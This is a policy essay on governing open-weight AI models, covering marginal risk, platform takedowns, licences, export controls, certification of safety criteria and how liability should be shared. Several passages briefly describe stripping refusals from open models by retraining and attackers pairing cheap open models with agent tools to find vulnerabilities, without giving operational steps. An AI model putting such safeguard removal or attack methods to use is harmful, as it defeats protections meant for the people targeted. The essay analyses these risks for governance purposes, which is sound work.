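However, those customers were using a monitored service, and a closed model is a fair baseline only if attackers can get past its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as a rough guide to what a determined attacker could get from it. The open release looks less dangerous against that baseline than it would against o3 with its safeguards working.

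A further objection is that small increases add up. Tse and colleagues warn that every release in a series may look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially. If each release raises the risk by a share g over the one before, n releases multiply it by

(1 + g)ⁿ

If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 5 per cent, the risk ends up 63 per cent higher, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

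Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. But a developer that holds back a model after the review may see a rival publish a similar one a month later, which is much the same problem as in Varian's models of shared security. Marginal risk is a reasonable test for one developer's decision, but a poor way to decide how much risk developers should create collectively.

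For Apertus the baseline hardly matters at present, because attackers can already download much more capable models.

### Platforms, licences and tracing

Removing a model from the main download sites is the closest thing to a recall. Casper and colleagues accept that this can make a model much harder to get, though existing copies keep circulating. But the platforms first have to find the models that break their rules. People have published thousands of open text models with the safeguards deliberately removed, and testing them all would be expensive.

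The record for images is worse. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Removals by platforms have not prevented this, and neither Casper and colleagues nor Tse and colleagues measure how much misuse removals do prevent.

Companies that run models for others have more control. Tse and colleagues count these companies' customer identity checks and usage monitoring among the main controls left after release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an opinion piece against broad restrictions on open models, also recommends focusing on the firms that provide access. Like a ban, this approach would work best for the largest models.

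Some developers rely on a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), such as BLOOM's, to ban certain uses. Anyone who publishes a derivative must pass on the restrictions, but Tse and colleagues report that these are not reliably preserved when people upload derivatives to platforms. They give no example of a RAIL stopping misuse.

Such a licence may still influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it gives a platform a clear reason to remove a model, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster who is already breaking criminal law.

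The methods for tracing derivatives mostly assume each model has one parent. They don't yet work well for models merged from several others or trained on another model's answers. Casper and colleagues also warn about false matches, which could lead a platform to remove an innocent developer's work. Even a correct match identifies only the model. It could show that a website selling fraudulent letters runs on Apertus, but not who is buying them.

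### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The order was effective, but its effect was far broader than its wording. No government could do the same to a model that people have already downloaded.

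Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right "chokepoints", meaning steps that a government can control and users can't easily avoid. Plausible candidates include a domestic developer's decision to publish, the supply of advanced chips, and the data centres that run the largest models.

There is little evidence on whether such controls would reduce misuse. A January 2025 US rule, since withdrawn, required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights, so it provides no evidence either way.

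The objections are mostly predictions too. A writer for the policy site Just Security argues that licensing open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article argues, like Hedlin, that a ban would steer other countries towards Chinese models. That seems likely for businesses and universities, which need some model to build on. The argument is weaker for attackers, who can already choose a Chinese model.

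Politics and constitutional law may limit the options further. Lawfare reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution. If they do, requiring a licence to publish them could face a serious court challenge.

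### Cyberattacks with cheap open models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). By its account, attackers combine "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with software written for security testers that lets AI agents search for weaknesses. The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The agents work faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. One of these tools was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

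This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show how much harm the models add. The NCSC didn't separate attacks using open models from those using resold access, so some of the attackers might switch to resold access if the open models disappeared. It also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no ability they previously lacked. The marginal risk therefore lies mostly in speed, cost and scale, which tests of what a model knows could easily miss.

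Police can pursue an attacker without controlling the weights. Fraud leaves a trail of payments and messages, and the NCSC finds that attacks by AI agents are currently "noisy" and easy to detect. But detecting an attack is much easier than arresting the attacker, especially one who is abroad. The FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups are using one of the tools, and those groups have little reason to fear their own police. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Tse and colleagues give figures for arrests or convictions, so their work doesn't measure deterrence.

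### Protecting the targets

According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly all the incidents it has seen. This is the expert judgement of an agency that deals with such incidents, not a measured result. AI can also help with security work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

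Organisations can take years to install a fix, as some did with Log4Shell, and an AI agent that can search continuously is more likely than a human attacker to find a server they forgot to patch.

Open models are also useful to defenders. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can run them on their own machines, adapt them and avoid depending on a few suppliers. A hospital investigating a break-in, for example, could analyse its records without sending them to an outside company. Truth on the Market similarly argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

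These uses may not offset the attacks. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong hospital server may cause the harm the attacker intended. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

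Other kinds of misuse need other defences. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence, and a bank can delay an unusual payment, without knowing which model the customer or the fraudster used. These checks also work against people who use closed models or no model at all. But they put much of the cost on organisations that had no say in the release, such as a small hospital that may have to hire more security staff.

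## Can certification include safety criteria?

A small hospital or a canton choosing an open model can't test it for every danger. With certification, a recognised body could examine the model once and state that it meets published criteria, so each adopter wouldn't have to repeat the work. An assessor can already certify some safety criteria, such as that a developer tested a model or that a particular model file passed a particular test, but nobody can yet certify that a model's safeguards will survive retraining. The Digital Public Goods Standard, an international benchmark that now covers open AI systems, includes safety questions for developers but sets no minimum result.

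### What a certificate needs

A certificate for an open model needs the same five things as a lift certificate: a fixed object, a measurable criterion, an independent assessor, a period of validity and a way to withdraw the certificate. A lift certificate covers one machine. An inspector who doesn't work for the manufacturer checks the lift against a written standard and signs a certificate that expires on a set date. If the lift becomes dangerous before then, the authority can withdraw the certificate and close the lift.

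Downloaded weights are easier to certify than a model that a company runs on its own servers and can change overnight. An assessor can identify a file by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long, and changing a single number in the file produces a different one. A canton could therefore check within minutes that its copy of Apertus matched the one the assessor had tested. The certificate should also cover the settings that come with the weights, since a wrong setting caused the fault that OnPrem.ai found.

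But a fingerprint doesn't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous. Featherless's compressed copy of Apertus would have a new fingerprint and no certificate, and so would a copy trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The version that Artificialy retrained for Ticino would also be uncertified, so the canton's translators would gain little from a certificate for the original. Assessors could offer a shorter set of tests for compressed copies and modest adaptations, but somebody would have to request and pay for them.

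A criterion is measurable if two assessors would apply it in the same way. "The weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence" is measurable, but "the model does no harm" isn't until someone specifies the harm, the use and an acceptable rate. Open weights help because any outsider can repeat a test on exactly the same file. Assessors also don't need the developer's permission, so their independence depends mostly on who funds the assessment.

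Certificates for model weights need an expiry date because people may discover new ways to misuse a model, even though its weights don't wear out as a lift does. Listings in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* last one year before reassessment. That is about right for software under steady development, though Apertus's developers aim to publish new weights every six months.

Withdrawal is the weakest point of safety certification, because removing a model from the register doesn't delete existing copies, and the certifier may not know who relies on them. Users of ordinary open software are already hard to identify. The Digital Public Goods Alliance reported in November 2026 that governments often adopt such software without telling its makers. Its researchers traced 244 active deployments of 18 products in 103 countries, using desk research, consultation with the makers and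 independent checks.

A certifier could partly solve this by publishing a list of valid fingerprints, which a deployer's software would download every day and check against its own copy of the model. The canton would learn of a withdrawal without telling anyone which model it used, though a fraudster would ignore the list.

### The Digital Public Goods Standard

Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started the Digital Public Goods Alliance in 2019, with UN backing. It recognises open software, data, content and AI systems that help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include better health and less poverty. Applicants must satisfy nine indicators, the last of which is "do no harm by design".

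The Alliance began accepting AI systems under new rules in May 2025. Its chief technology officer, Ricardo Mirón Torres, explains the rules in the post *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*.

| Part of the application | What the developer must provide | What decides whether it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All the data used to train, validate and test the system | Public availability under an accepted open licence |
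| Code | The code for preparing data, training, testing and running the model | Public availability under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative |
| Model | The architecture and the weights | Public availability under open-source terms |
| Model documentation | Intended and unsuitable uses, performance figures, known weaknesses and biases | Whether the information is there |
| Data documentation | Sources, collection, cleaning, labelling, quality and limits | Whether the information is there |
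| "Do no harm" | An account of risks, tests and countermeasures | Whether the information is there |

In the "do no harm" part, developers report under five headings. Proportionality covers the system's effects on people, especially vulnerable groups, and any consultation with them. Bias and fairness covers how developers look for unequal treatment and correct it. Risks and harms covers validation tests, possible misuse and any guardrails, and mitigations covers quality checks, security and human oversight. Transparency covers what users learn about how the system reaches its outputs.

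A developer must show that the data, code and weights are open, but only has to describe the safety work. Mirón Torres lists no minimum accuracy, no maximum rate of harmful answers and no requirement that a guardrail work. Suppose a translation model leaves out one sentence in fifty. Its developer could report the fault, name migration applicants among the people at risk, and still qualify. A canton could then check its translations, but the disclosure isn't evidence that the model is safe enough for migration papers.

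In August 2024, a working group of more than 50 people, which the Alliance had convened with UNICEF, advised it to go further. Gimpel's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that the group wanted to make three safety documents compulsory: a risk assessment for the model's intended uses, a guide to responsible use, and a plan for building safety into the design. The adopted rules encourage a fuller risk assessment but don't require one.

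The working group would have accepted a model whose developer could not publish all the data, as long as other people got enough information to replicate the work. It suggested samples, synthetic data or controlled access for the data that could not be published. The Alliance decided to require all the data, which made its final rules stricter on openness than the group had advised, though they are more lenient on safety.

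Reviewers can make mistakes even about openness. *What datasets have been classified as Digital Public Goods?* (2024), an outside check of the registry, found a dataset whose application named one open licence while the project's website led to another. It also questioned why the Alliance had classed a research prototype as open data. Both cases predate the AI rules, but judging whether a guardrail works is much harder than reading a licence.

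### The United Nations University study

In June 2026 the United Nations University published a study, also called *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, which the Asian Development Bank had commissioned. Serge Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and then surveyed 37 others, whom they recruited by email and through LinkedIn. Of the 20 interviewees who answered the question, nine said AI needed its own definition of a digital public good, four said it didn't, and seven preferred to extend the existing definition.

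The survey asked people to rate ten attributes from 1 to 5. Free access without interference from third parties scored highest, at 4.70, and "do no harm" and privacy both scored 4.62. "Open-source" scored 4.38, lower than every other attribute except being free of charge. People who rated "open-source" higher tended to rate public benefit lower, and Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that maximum openness can conflict with safe, beneficial outcomes.

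The survey is weak evidence of this conflict, though the conflict may be real. In a sample of 37, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.32 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, so about two would pass that test by chance even if none of the attributes were related. The survey also measured what experts consider important, not whether open systems do more harm.

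The study's most quoted finding is that no AI system had met the Standard by 2025. However, its own summary says "very few" do, and UN ODET's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026), the press release from the UN's digital technology office, says "few". The registry has since listed 3 AI systems among its 243 entries, just over 1 per cent. These three may not all have qualified under the 2025 rules, because the Alliance had recognised at least one AI model before it wrote them. That model, Project AEDES, was a prototype for predicting disease outbreaks from Google searches.

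Stinckwich and colleagues make ten recommendations, and two of them would bring safety closer to the centre of the certificate:

- **A risk annex.** Every applicant or deployer would report on a small set of compulsory indicators covering social and economic value, risk, long-term upkeep and the health of the community that maintains the system. Governments could then compare systems on more than their openness.
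- **A responsibility map and redress.** A public document would state who handles the data records, updates, incidents, warnings to users, access for auditors, complaints and remedies. It would distinguish developers, maintainers, deployers, purchasing authorities and auditors. Systems with larger effects on people would also need a formal way for users to challenge them.

The annex would be a real improvement if its indicators had fixed definitions, because the reported numbers could then be compared, but it still wouldn't set a threshold for passing. Stinckwich and colleagues leave open how to verify the reports without overburdening applicants.

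A responsibility map would help the migration applicant more directly. If Ticino's translation tool had one, the applicant could learn where to complain and whether Artificialy or the canton had to correct the fault. But ETH Zurich can't draw up this map when it publishes Apertus, because it doesn't know who will deploy the model and can't impose duties on them. Certifiers should probably require a developer to state only its own duties, and ask for a complete map when someone puts the model into a public service. Redress belongs at that later stage too, since only the canton can reopen its decision.

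### Openness as a threshold

Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) replied for the Alliance the same month in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*. They welcome the study but reject its main proposal on openness. Stinckwich and colleagues want to use the Model Openness Framework, which grades releases into three classes, to describe degrees of openness. They would also let some systems keep sensitive data under controlled access. The Alliance instead requires the framework's highest class, including open training data.

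Gimpel and Mirón Torres argue that the training-data requirement keeps the other criteria, including "do no harm", meaningful, and that loosening it would gradually weaken them. They accept that some useful systems will fail certification as a result. They propose developing better ways to govern sensitive data before relaxing the requirement, and they are reviewing the open-data clause.

The Alliance could keep its strict threshold for openness and add another for safety. A certificate needs a threshold so that buyers know whether a model passed, and open data helps outsiders look for bias and private information. But the current threshold produces odd results. A medical model trained on confidential patient records can't qualify, however well it protects those records and however good its test results are, while a model trained on public text can qualify with poor safety results as long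 as its developer describes them.

Gimpel and Mirón Torres reply that the Standard already covers the request for a risk annex by requiring documentation and recommending a risk assessment. This only partly answers the study, which asked for measurable indicators. They treat responsibility maps as a task for the wider community of funders, governments and standard-setters.

In October 2026 the Alliance launched a collection of digital public goods for AI, which began with items such as language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGs for AI Collection*, the selection criteria build on the Standard and are meant to identify products that are safe, secure and suited to places with few resources. This seems a sensible way to try out safety requirements, since a product left out of the collection could still keep its basic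 recognition as a digital public good.

### Open licences and harmful uses

A certifier can't require a licence to be open source and also to ban fraud, weapons development or unlawful surveillance. The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's test for software licences, forbids discrimination against any field of use, so a licence that bans particular uses fails even if nobody objects to the bans.

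The Alliance's working group considered making an exception for Responsible AI Licences like BLOOM's and decided against it. As Gimpel reports, some members objected that such licences take away the freedom to use a public good for any purpose. Others feared that the licences give developers a "false sense of security" and replace proper safety work. The group concluded that the licences cannot prevent harm because they are too hard to enforce.

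One of the study's interviewees explained why even a very mild restriction causes trouble. If a licence forbids breaking the law, a user in another country has to ask the owner which country's law it means, and open source works partly because nobody has to contact the owner before using the code. Stinckwich and colleagues still see some value in Responsible AI Licences as a statement of what developers expect, alongside other forms of oversight.

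Certifiers can avoid much of the conflict by putting conditions on the developer instead of the user. They could require tests for likely misuse, or refuse a certificate to a model whose dangerous abilities outweigh its benefits, without changing anyone's rights under the licence. They could also control the use of the certification mark, so that anyone could still retrain the model for any purpose but couldn't advertise the result as certified.

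A separate certificate could cover hosting services. Public AI bans fraud and malware on its service and can close accounts. A certifier could require those rules without changing the licence on the weights.

A strict reviewer might decide that the use policy on Apertus's download page makes its terms less than open. If the developers removed the policy from that page to qualify for certification, they would lose some of their ability to warn users, which would undermine the certificate's purpose of rewarding safe design.

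### Attestations, badges and a proposed trade

Other schemes check different things and offer different rewards.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who checks | What the applicant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Public Goods Standard | Openness, documentation and public purpose | The Alliance's secretariat | A listing for one year |
| Article 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act | The cybersecurity of free and open-source software | Developers, users or third parties, under rules the European Commission may set | Evidence for manufacturers that use the software |
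| OpenSSF Best Practices Badge | How a software project works | Mostly the project itself | A passing, silver or gold badge |
| Manhattan Institute plan | The risks of a company's open-weight release | Independent evaluators | Legal protection for cooperation between companies |

Article 25 allows the Commission to create voluntary programmes for attesting that free software meets some or all of the Act's security requirements. A manufacturer has to check the free components in its products, and an attestation would let many manufacturers rely on one examination. According to the Act's preamble, developers, manufacturers, users and public administrations should all be able to start or finance an attestation. That is attractive for a project like Apertus, whose users may have more money for testing than its researchers do. However, the programmes would cover only cybersecurity, and the Act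 does not make clear whether weights count as software.

The Open Source Security Foundation's badge is cheaper and quicker. A project answers questions on a public website, software checks some of the answers, and anyone can read the rest. Among other requirements for the basic badge, a project must explain how to report vulnerabilities and respond to reports within 14 days. Most of these requirements would suit an AI model project with little change. Apertus could publish a reporting address, name the people who answer it and record how quickly they reply.

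The xz backdoor shows a limit of such badges. To earn gold, a project needs at least two significant contributors from different organisations, which is a sensible precaution against relying on one exhausted volunteer. Jia Tan, the attacker, would have appeared to help xz meet that criterion, because it doesn't test whether a contributor is malicious.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a much larger reward, protection from antitrust law. American AI companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against the theft and copying of their models. Companies would receive it if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

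This puts the assessment at the right time, while the company can still withhold the weights. But a company that wanted the legal protection without having to release its model might be happy to fail. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals will copy them. The government would need to decide how many times a company could fail before losing the protection. It would also need evaluators who could resist pressure to keep to the release schedule, since a delay would break the promise that makes the plan useful to outside developers.

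### Process, performance and durability

Safety criteria require three kinds of evidence. Process criteria require evidence that the developer did the testing, performance criteria that the model passed, and durability criteria that its safeguards survive modification.

Certifiers can already use process criteria, such as requiring a dated test report, the fingerprint of the tested file, the test questions and answers, and the names of outside testers. For open weights, they should also ask whether the developer tested a version without its refusals, as the Apertus team did. An assessor can confirm each of these without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But a developer can follow a good process, get alarming results and release the model anyway, so a certifier should at least require the developer to publish the results and explain the decision.

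Certifiers could already apply performance criteria to narrow uses. For example, they could test whether Apertus leaves out fewer than one sentence in a thousand when it translates residence papers from German into Italian. About 3,000 sentences without an omission would support that claim, provided they came from papers typical of those an office receives, including bad scans. Artificialy's score of 94 per cent for Ticino's version isn't certification, because the company ran its own tests, but an outside assessor could run similar ones.

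Developers may also train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. This is easier to catch with fully open models, since the assessor can search the training data for the questions. That is a good safety argument for the Alliance's data rule. Assessors should still keep some questions private and replace them at each renewal.

Certification cannot yet cover a general claim that a model is safe. An error rate that is acceptable for drafting a newsletter is far too high for recommending a drug dose, and nobody can test every use. When assessors test whether a model will help with serious crimes, a pass on the released version may show only that its refusals work, and another person can remove them.

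Researchers can measure the remaining criterion, durability, by how much training it takes to undo a safeguard, but retraining is still cheap enough that nobody can honestly certify a model as tamper-proof. An assessor could certify something more limited, for example that a named team with $1,000 worth of computing failed to restore a particular ability in a week. That would be weak evidence of what a better team could do with the same money.

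Because the weights are public, anyone could test the claim that a model's safeguards are durable, and the certificate could lapse as soon as someone disproved it. This rule would help keep certificates accurate, but it wouldn't undo the release, so a developer shouldn't publish a model that is acceptable only if its safeguards hold. For now, durability results are more useful as published measurements than as a condition for safety certification.

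### False assurance, fees and small projects

A certificate might make people less careful. Participants in a June 2025 workshop for the United Nations University study warned that "rubber-stamp" approvals could create false trust. The Alliance's own language adds to that risk. Gimpel and Taneja (2026) describe the Standard as a "verifiable framework" that ensures technology is safe as well as accessible. A canton could easily conclude that someone had tested the model and found it safe, but the 2025 rules don't require such testing.

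Certifiers can reduce the danger by stating what they checked. "Openness verified, safety information supplied" would be a fair label for the current Standard. A performance certificate could state the tested use and the expiry date on its front page. People will still skip the details, so a public body should have to confirm that its own use matches the certified one before relying on the certificate. Stinckwich and colleagues also propose tying funding and renewal to regular reports on incidents and results, which would give officials a reason to look again after the first approval.

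Assessors who depend on applicants for money have a reason to please them. Even an honest test can mislead if applicants choose which results to publish. Suppose a certifier requires 299 answers without a failure, and a model fails once in every hundred answers. It has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If its developer can hire ten assessors, or take the test ten times with different questions, the chance of at least one pass is

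1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent. A certifier can prevent this by registering each test before it starts and publishing the failures. It could also collect fees into a common fund and choose the assessor itself, so that an applicant couldn't take its business to somebody more lenient.

The Alliance has a different conflict. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, its secretariat both maintains the Standard and judges applications. Some of the Alliance's 60 members also submit their own products. Kenya, for example, plans to nominate at least two. This conflict is manageable when the main question is whether a licence is open, because outsiders can check this. If the Alliance added pass marks for safety, it would do better to leave the testing to outside laboratories. Statutory audits, such as those Illinois will require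 of large developers from 2028, may give these laboratories experience.

Small projects have the best reason to object to safety criteria, because testing costs much more than documentation. The working group was already concerned about small teams' limited resources when it discussed documentation, and proposed templates to save them work. If only rich developers can afford testing, the certificate may identify the best-funded models instead of the safest. Gimpel and Taneja suggest that the Standard's requirements may be easier to meet for small models built for one task. This is plausible, since these models have less data to publish and a narrower use to test.

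Certifiers could also ask for less at first. A student group publishing an experimental model might supply only basic documents and a contact address, without making any claim about performance. If a hospital later wanted to use the model with patients, the hospital or its funder could pay for tests of that use, and other hospitals could reuse the results. Models with potentially dangerous abilities shouldn't get this lighter treatment, even if their developers are small. A team that can't afford to test such a model can choose not to publish the weights.

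## On what principle should an obligation be assigned?

A rule that requires a small team to test a dangerous model or keep its weights private puts the burden of safety on the developer. One could defend that rule by arguing that the developer controls the release, can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, benefits from the model, or created the risk. All four arguments usually justify giving the obligation to the company when it runs a model on its own servers and charges for it, but they can justify giving it to different people once the weights are public.

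### Control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues for the first principle in his July 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. With a closed model, one company makes most of the important decisions. Publishing the weights divides those decisions among several parties, and Buytaert wants each party to be responsible for its own. The developer would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and a site that distributes the weights would be responsible for showing where a file came from and keeping it intact. A company that builds a product would be responsible for what the model can reach. For example, a model may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the product has permission to run it. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

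Drupal already works this way. The project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with its code, but its security team coordinates the disclosure of flaws in that code. Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the one that approves drugs in the United States, but now thinks cars are a better comparison, because a drug has a few approved uses and a general-purpose model has far too many to approve. The law sets separate rules for car manufacturers and drivers. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

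Control shows who could have acted, but not how much they should have done. A developer has complete control over its training data, for example, and could keep filtering it indefinitely. Assigning obligations by control also risks rewarding developers for giving it up. Buytaert avoids most of this risk by treating the release as a separate decision for which the developer remains responsible.

Dividing responsibility can also leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computerised societies were losing accountability, partly because of "many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible when many contribute to a harmful result. The other barriers Nissenbaum identified were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum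 wrote with three co-authors, found that these barriers also affect machine learning. Open weights probably make the problem of many hands worse because, as Casper and colleagues point out, open models are often modified in many stages, sometimes in several countries.

Suppose a translation for the migration office in Ticino leaves out a sentence. The developers of Apertus trained it on bad scans, Artificialy didn't test for them, and the canton didn't check that the translation had as many sentences as the original. Each could have caught the fault, and each can blame the other two. Buytaert accepts that several parties may be responsible for the same incident, which seems right, but that doesn't settle how much each should pay.

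### Cheapest prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The aim is to minimize the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them (Posner, 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). In the simplest version of this approach, the law makes the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible.

The economist Steven Shavell put this into mathematics. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, lets x be what someone spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. Society wants the smallest value of

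x + p(x)·h

Under strict liability, a person who causes an accident always pays for all the harm, and so chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, the person pays only if they took less care than the law requires. If courts set that standard correctly, meeting it costs less than falling short and paying damages, so the person again chooses the level that is best for society.

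Shavell notes that looking for a single cheapest avoider makes sense only if one party's precautions alone can prevent the accident. If filtering the training data prevents some harms and a guard on a hosted service prevents others, society may need both.

A court also needs a lot of information to work out the best level of care. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, suggest a simpler question: who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result? For training data, that is the developer, and for a hosted service, it is usually the operator. For a private copy, it may be the user, who in the worst cases intends the harm.

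### Benefit and created risk

A third principle is that whoever gains from an activity should bear its losses. The EU comes close to this when it exempts non-commercial open-source software from product liability. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) also comes close when it criticises liability proposals that fail to distinguish developers at a pre-commercial stage from the "economic operators" who commercialise the risk. The principle is hard to apply to a free model, because thousands of users gain from it and the developer may gain almost nothing.

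The fourth principle concerns who exposed the victim to danger. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) compares the risks people impose on each other. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a pilot endangers people below who pose no similar danger to the pilot. If the plane falls on them, the pilot should pay unless there is a good excuse, and the usefulness of flying is not one.

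The table applies the four principles to the missing sentence in Ticino and to a fraudster who writes letters with a private copy of Apertus.

| Principle | Missing sentence | Fraudulent letters |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The canton and Artificialy for the translation service; the developers for training and release | The fraudster; the developers only for the decision to release |
| Cheapest prevention | Probably the canton, which can count sentences | Perhaps a bank that can delay the payment |
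| Benefit | The canton, which saves translation work | The fraudster |
| Created risk | The canton, and the developers less directly | The fraudster, and arguably the developers |

Calabresi's principle aims to reduce losses, so it assigns responsibility to the party that can do this most cheaply, which may have done nothing wrong. The bank could therefore be held responsible even though it neither made nor used the model.

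### What the rules do to an open model

An invented example, with all figures in millions a year, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. An open-weight model brings society benefits of 30, of which its developer captures only 0.5. It also causes harm of 10 to people who don't use it, 6 through hosted services and 4 through private copies. The developer can spend 1 to filter the training data, which prevents 2 of the harm from private copies. The deployers who run the hosted services can spend 1.5 to install guards, which prevent 5 of the hosted harm.

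| Outcome | Benefit | Harm | Precautions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without precautions | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Release with filtering | 30 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Release with guards | 30 | 5 | 1.5 | 23.5 |
| Release with both | 30 | 3 | 2.5 | 24.5 |

Both precautions are worth taking, and together they leave harm of 3. Of that, 1 comes from hosted services and 2 from private copies.

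If the developer has to pay for all the harm, deployers have no reason to spend anything on guards. Releasing the weights would then cost the developer 9 with a filter (1 for the filter and 8 in damages) or 10 without one, and would earn it only 0.5. So it keeps the weights private, and society loses a model that would have been worth 21 even with careless deployers. Careful deployers wouldn't change the decision, because the developer would still pay 4 in total.

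With no liability, the developer saves 1 by not filtering and the deployers save 1.5 by not installing guards. This resembles the free-riding in Varian's models, except that here the losses fall on outsiders. The net benefit is 20, which is 4.5 below the best outcome but far above zero. In this example, holding the developer liable for everything is worse than having no liability.

A better rule makes each party pay only for the harm that its own precaution would have prevented. The deployers install the guards, which cost 1.5 and spare them 5 in liability. If the developer releases the model, it will filter, because the filter costs 1 and spares it 2 in liability. But the developer earns only 0.5 from release, less than the cost of the filter, so it still withholds the model. A grant of just over 0.5 would lead it to release the model and give society a net benefit of 24.5. Even a well-designed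 liability rule can therefore fail when a developer gives most of the benefit away.

Fixed shares of the damages don't work well either. If the developer pays 40 per cent of all harm, the filter costs it 1 but saves it only 0.8. Shavell shows that strict liability generally has this problem when several parties act separately, because each bears only part of the loss it could prevent. Under negligence, a careless party faces the whole loss if everyone else has been careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI supply chains and warns that any party not exposed to liability will underinvest in prevention.

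Safety standards can go wrong in a similar way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's model. In a simple version, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which they split equally, and each spends the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1, and the developer makes a profit of 0.75. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.9, and the developer receives 0.9 without spending anything. The developer therefore stops investing, and total safety drops from 1 to 0.9. Requiring the developer to add at least 0.5 as well brings the total back to 1.

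This backfiring can happen only if the developer would have invested in safety without the rule. A company that profits from what others build on its weights may do so. Backfiring is less likely for a university that gets no share of the revenue and works on safety for other reasons. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several firms competing to sell products based on one provider's model, and finds that minimum standards on the provider and the firms increase investment in safety.

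An article from the Cato Institute makes a serious case for having one party, the carmaker, pay for all accident costs, on the grounds that carmakers can best reduce those costs and insure against them, while drivers and courts are poor at weighing the costs and benefits of care. But a carmaker can add the expected cost of accidents to the price of each car, and a publisher of free weights can't do this because it charges nothing.

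### When withholding is right

Suppose the same model also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses a private copy to cause a disaster, with harm of 50,000 (50 billion in ordinary figures). Neither the filter nor the guards can reduce this risk. The expected harm is 50 a year, so even with both precautions society expects to lose 25.5 a year from the release, and the developer should withhold the model. Release would break even at a yearly disaster probability of 24.5 ÷ 50,000, or about 1 in 2,000.

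Only the marginal risk should count. If attackers could use another model nearly as well, withholding this one might remove just a fifth of the danger. Releasing it would then add 10 a year in expected harm, and release would be worthwhile again. However, honest users could probably switch to the other model too, so the benefit of release would also be smaller than 30.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it were clear that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open model that met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

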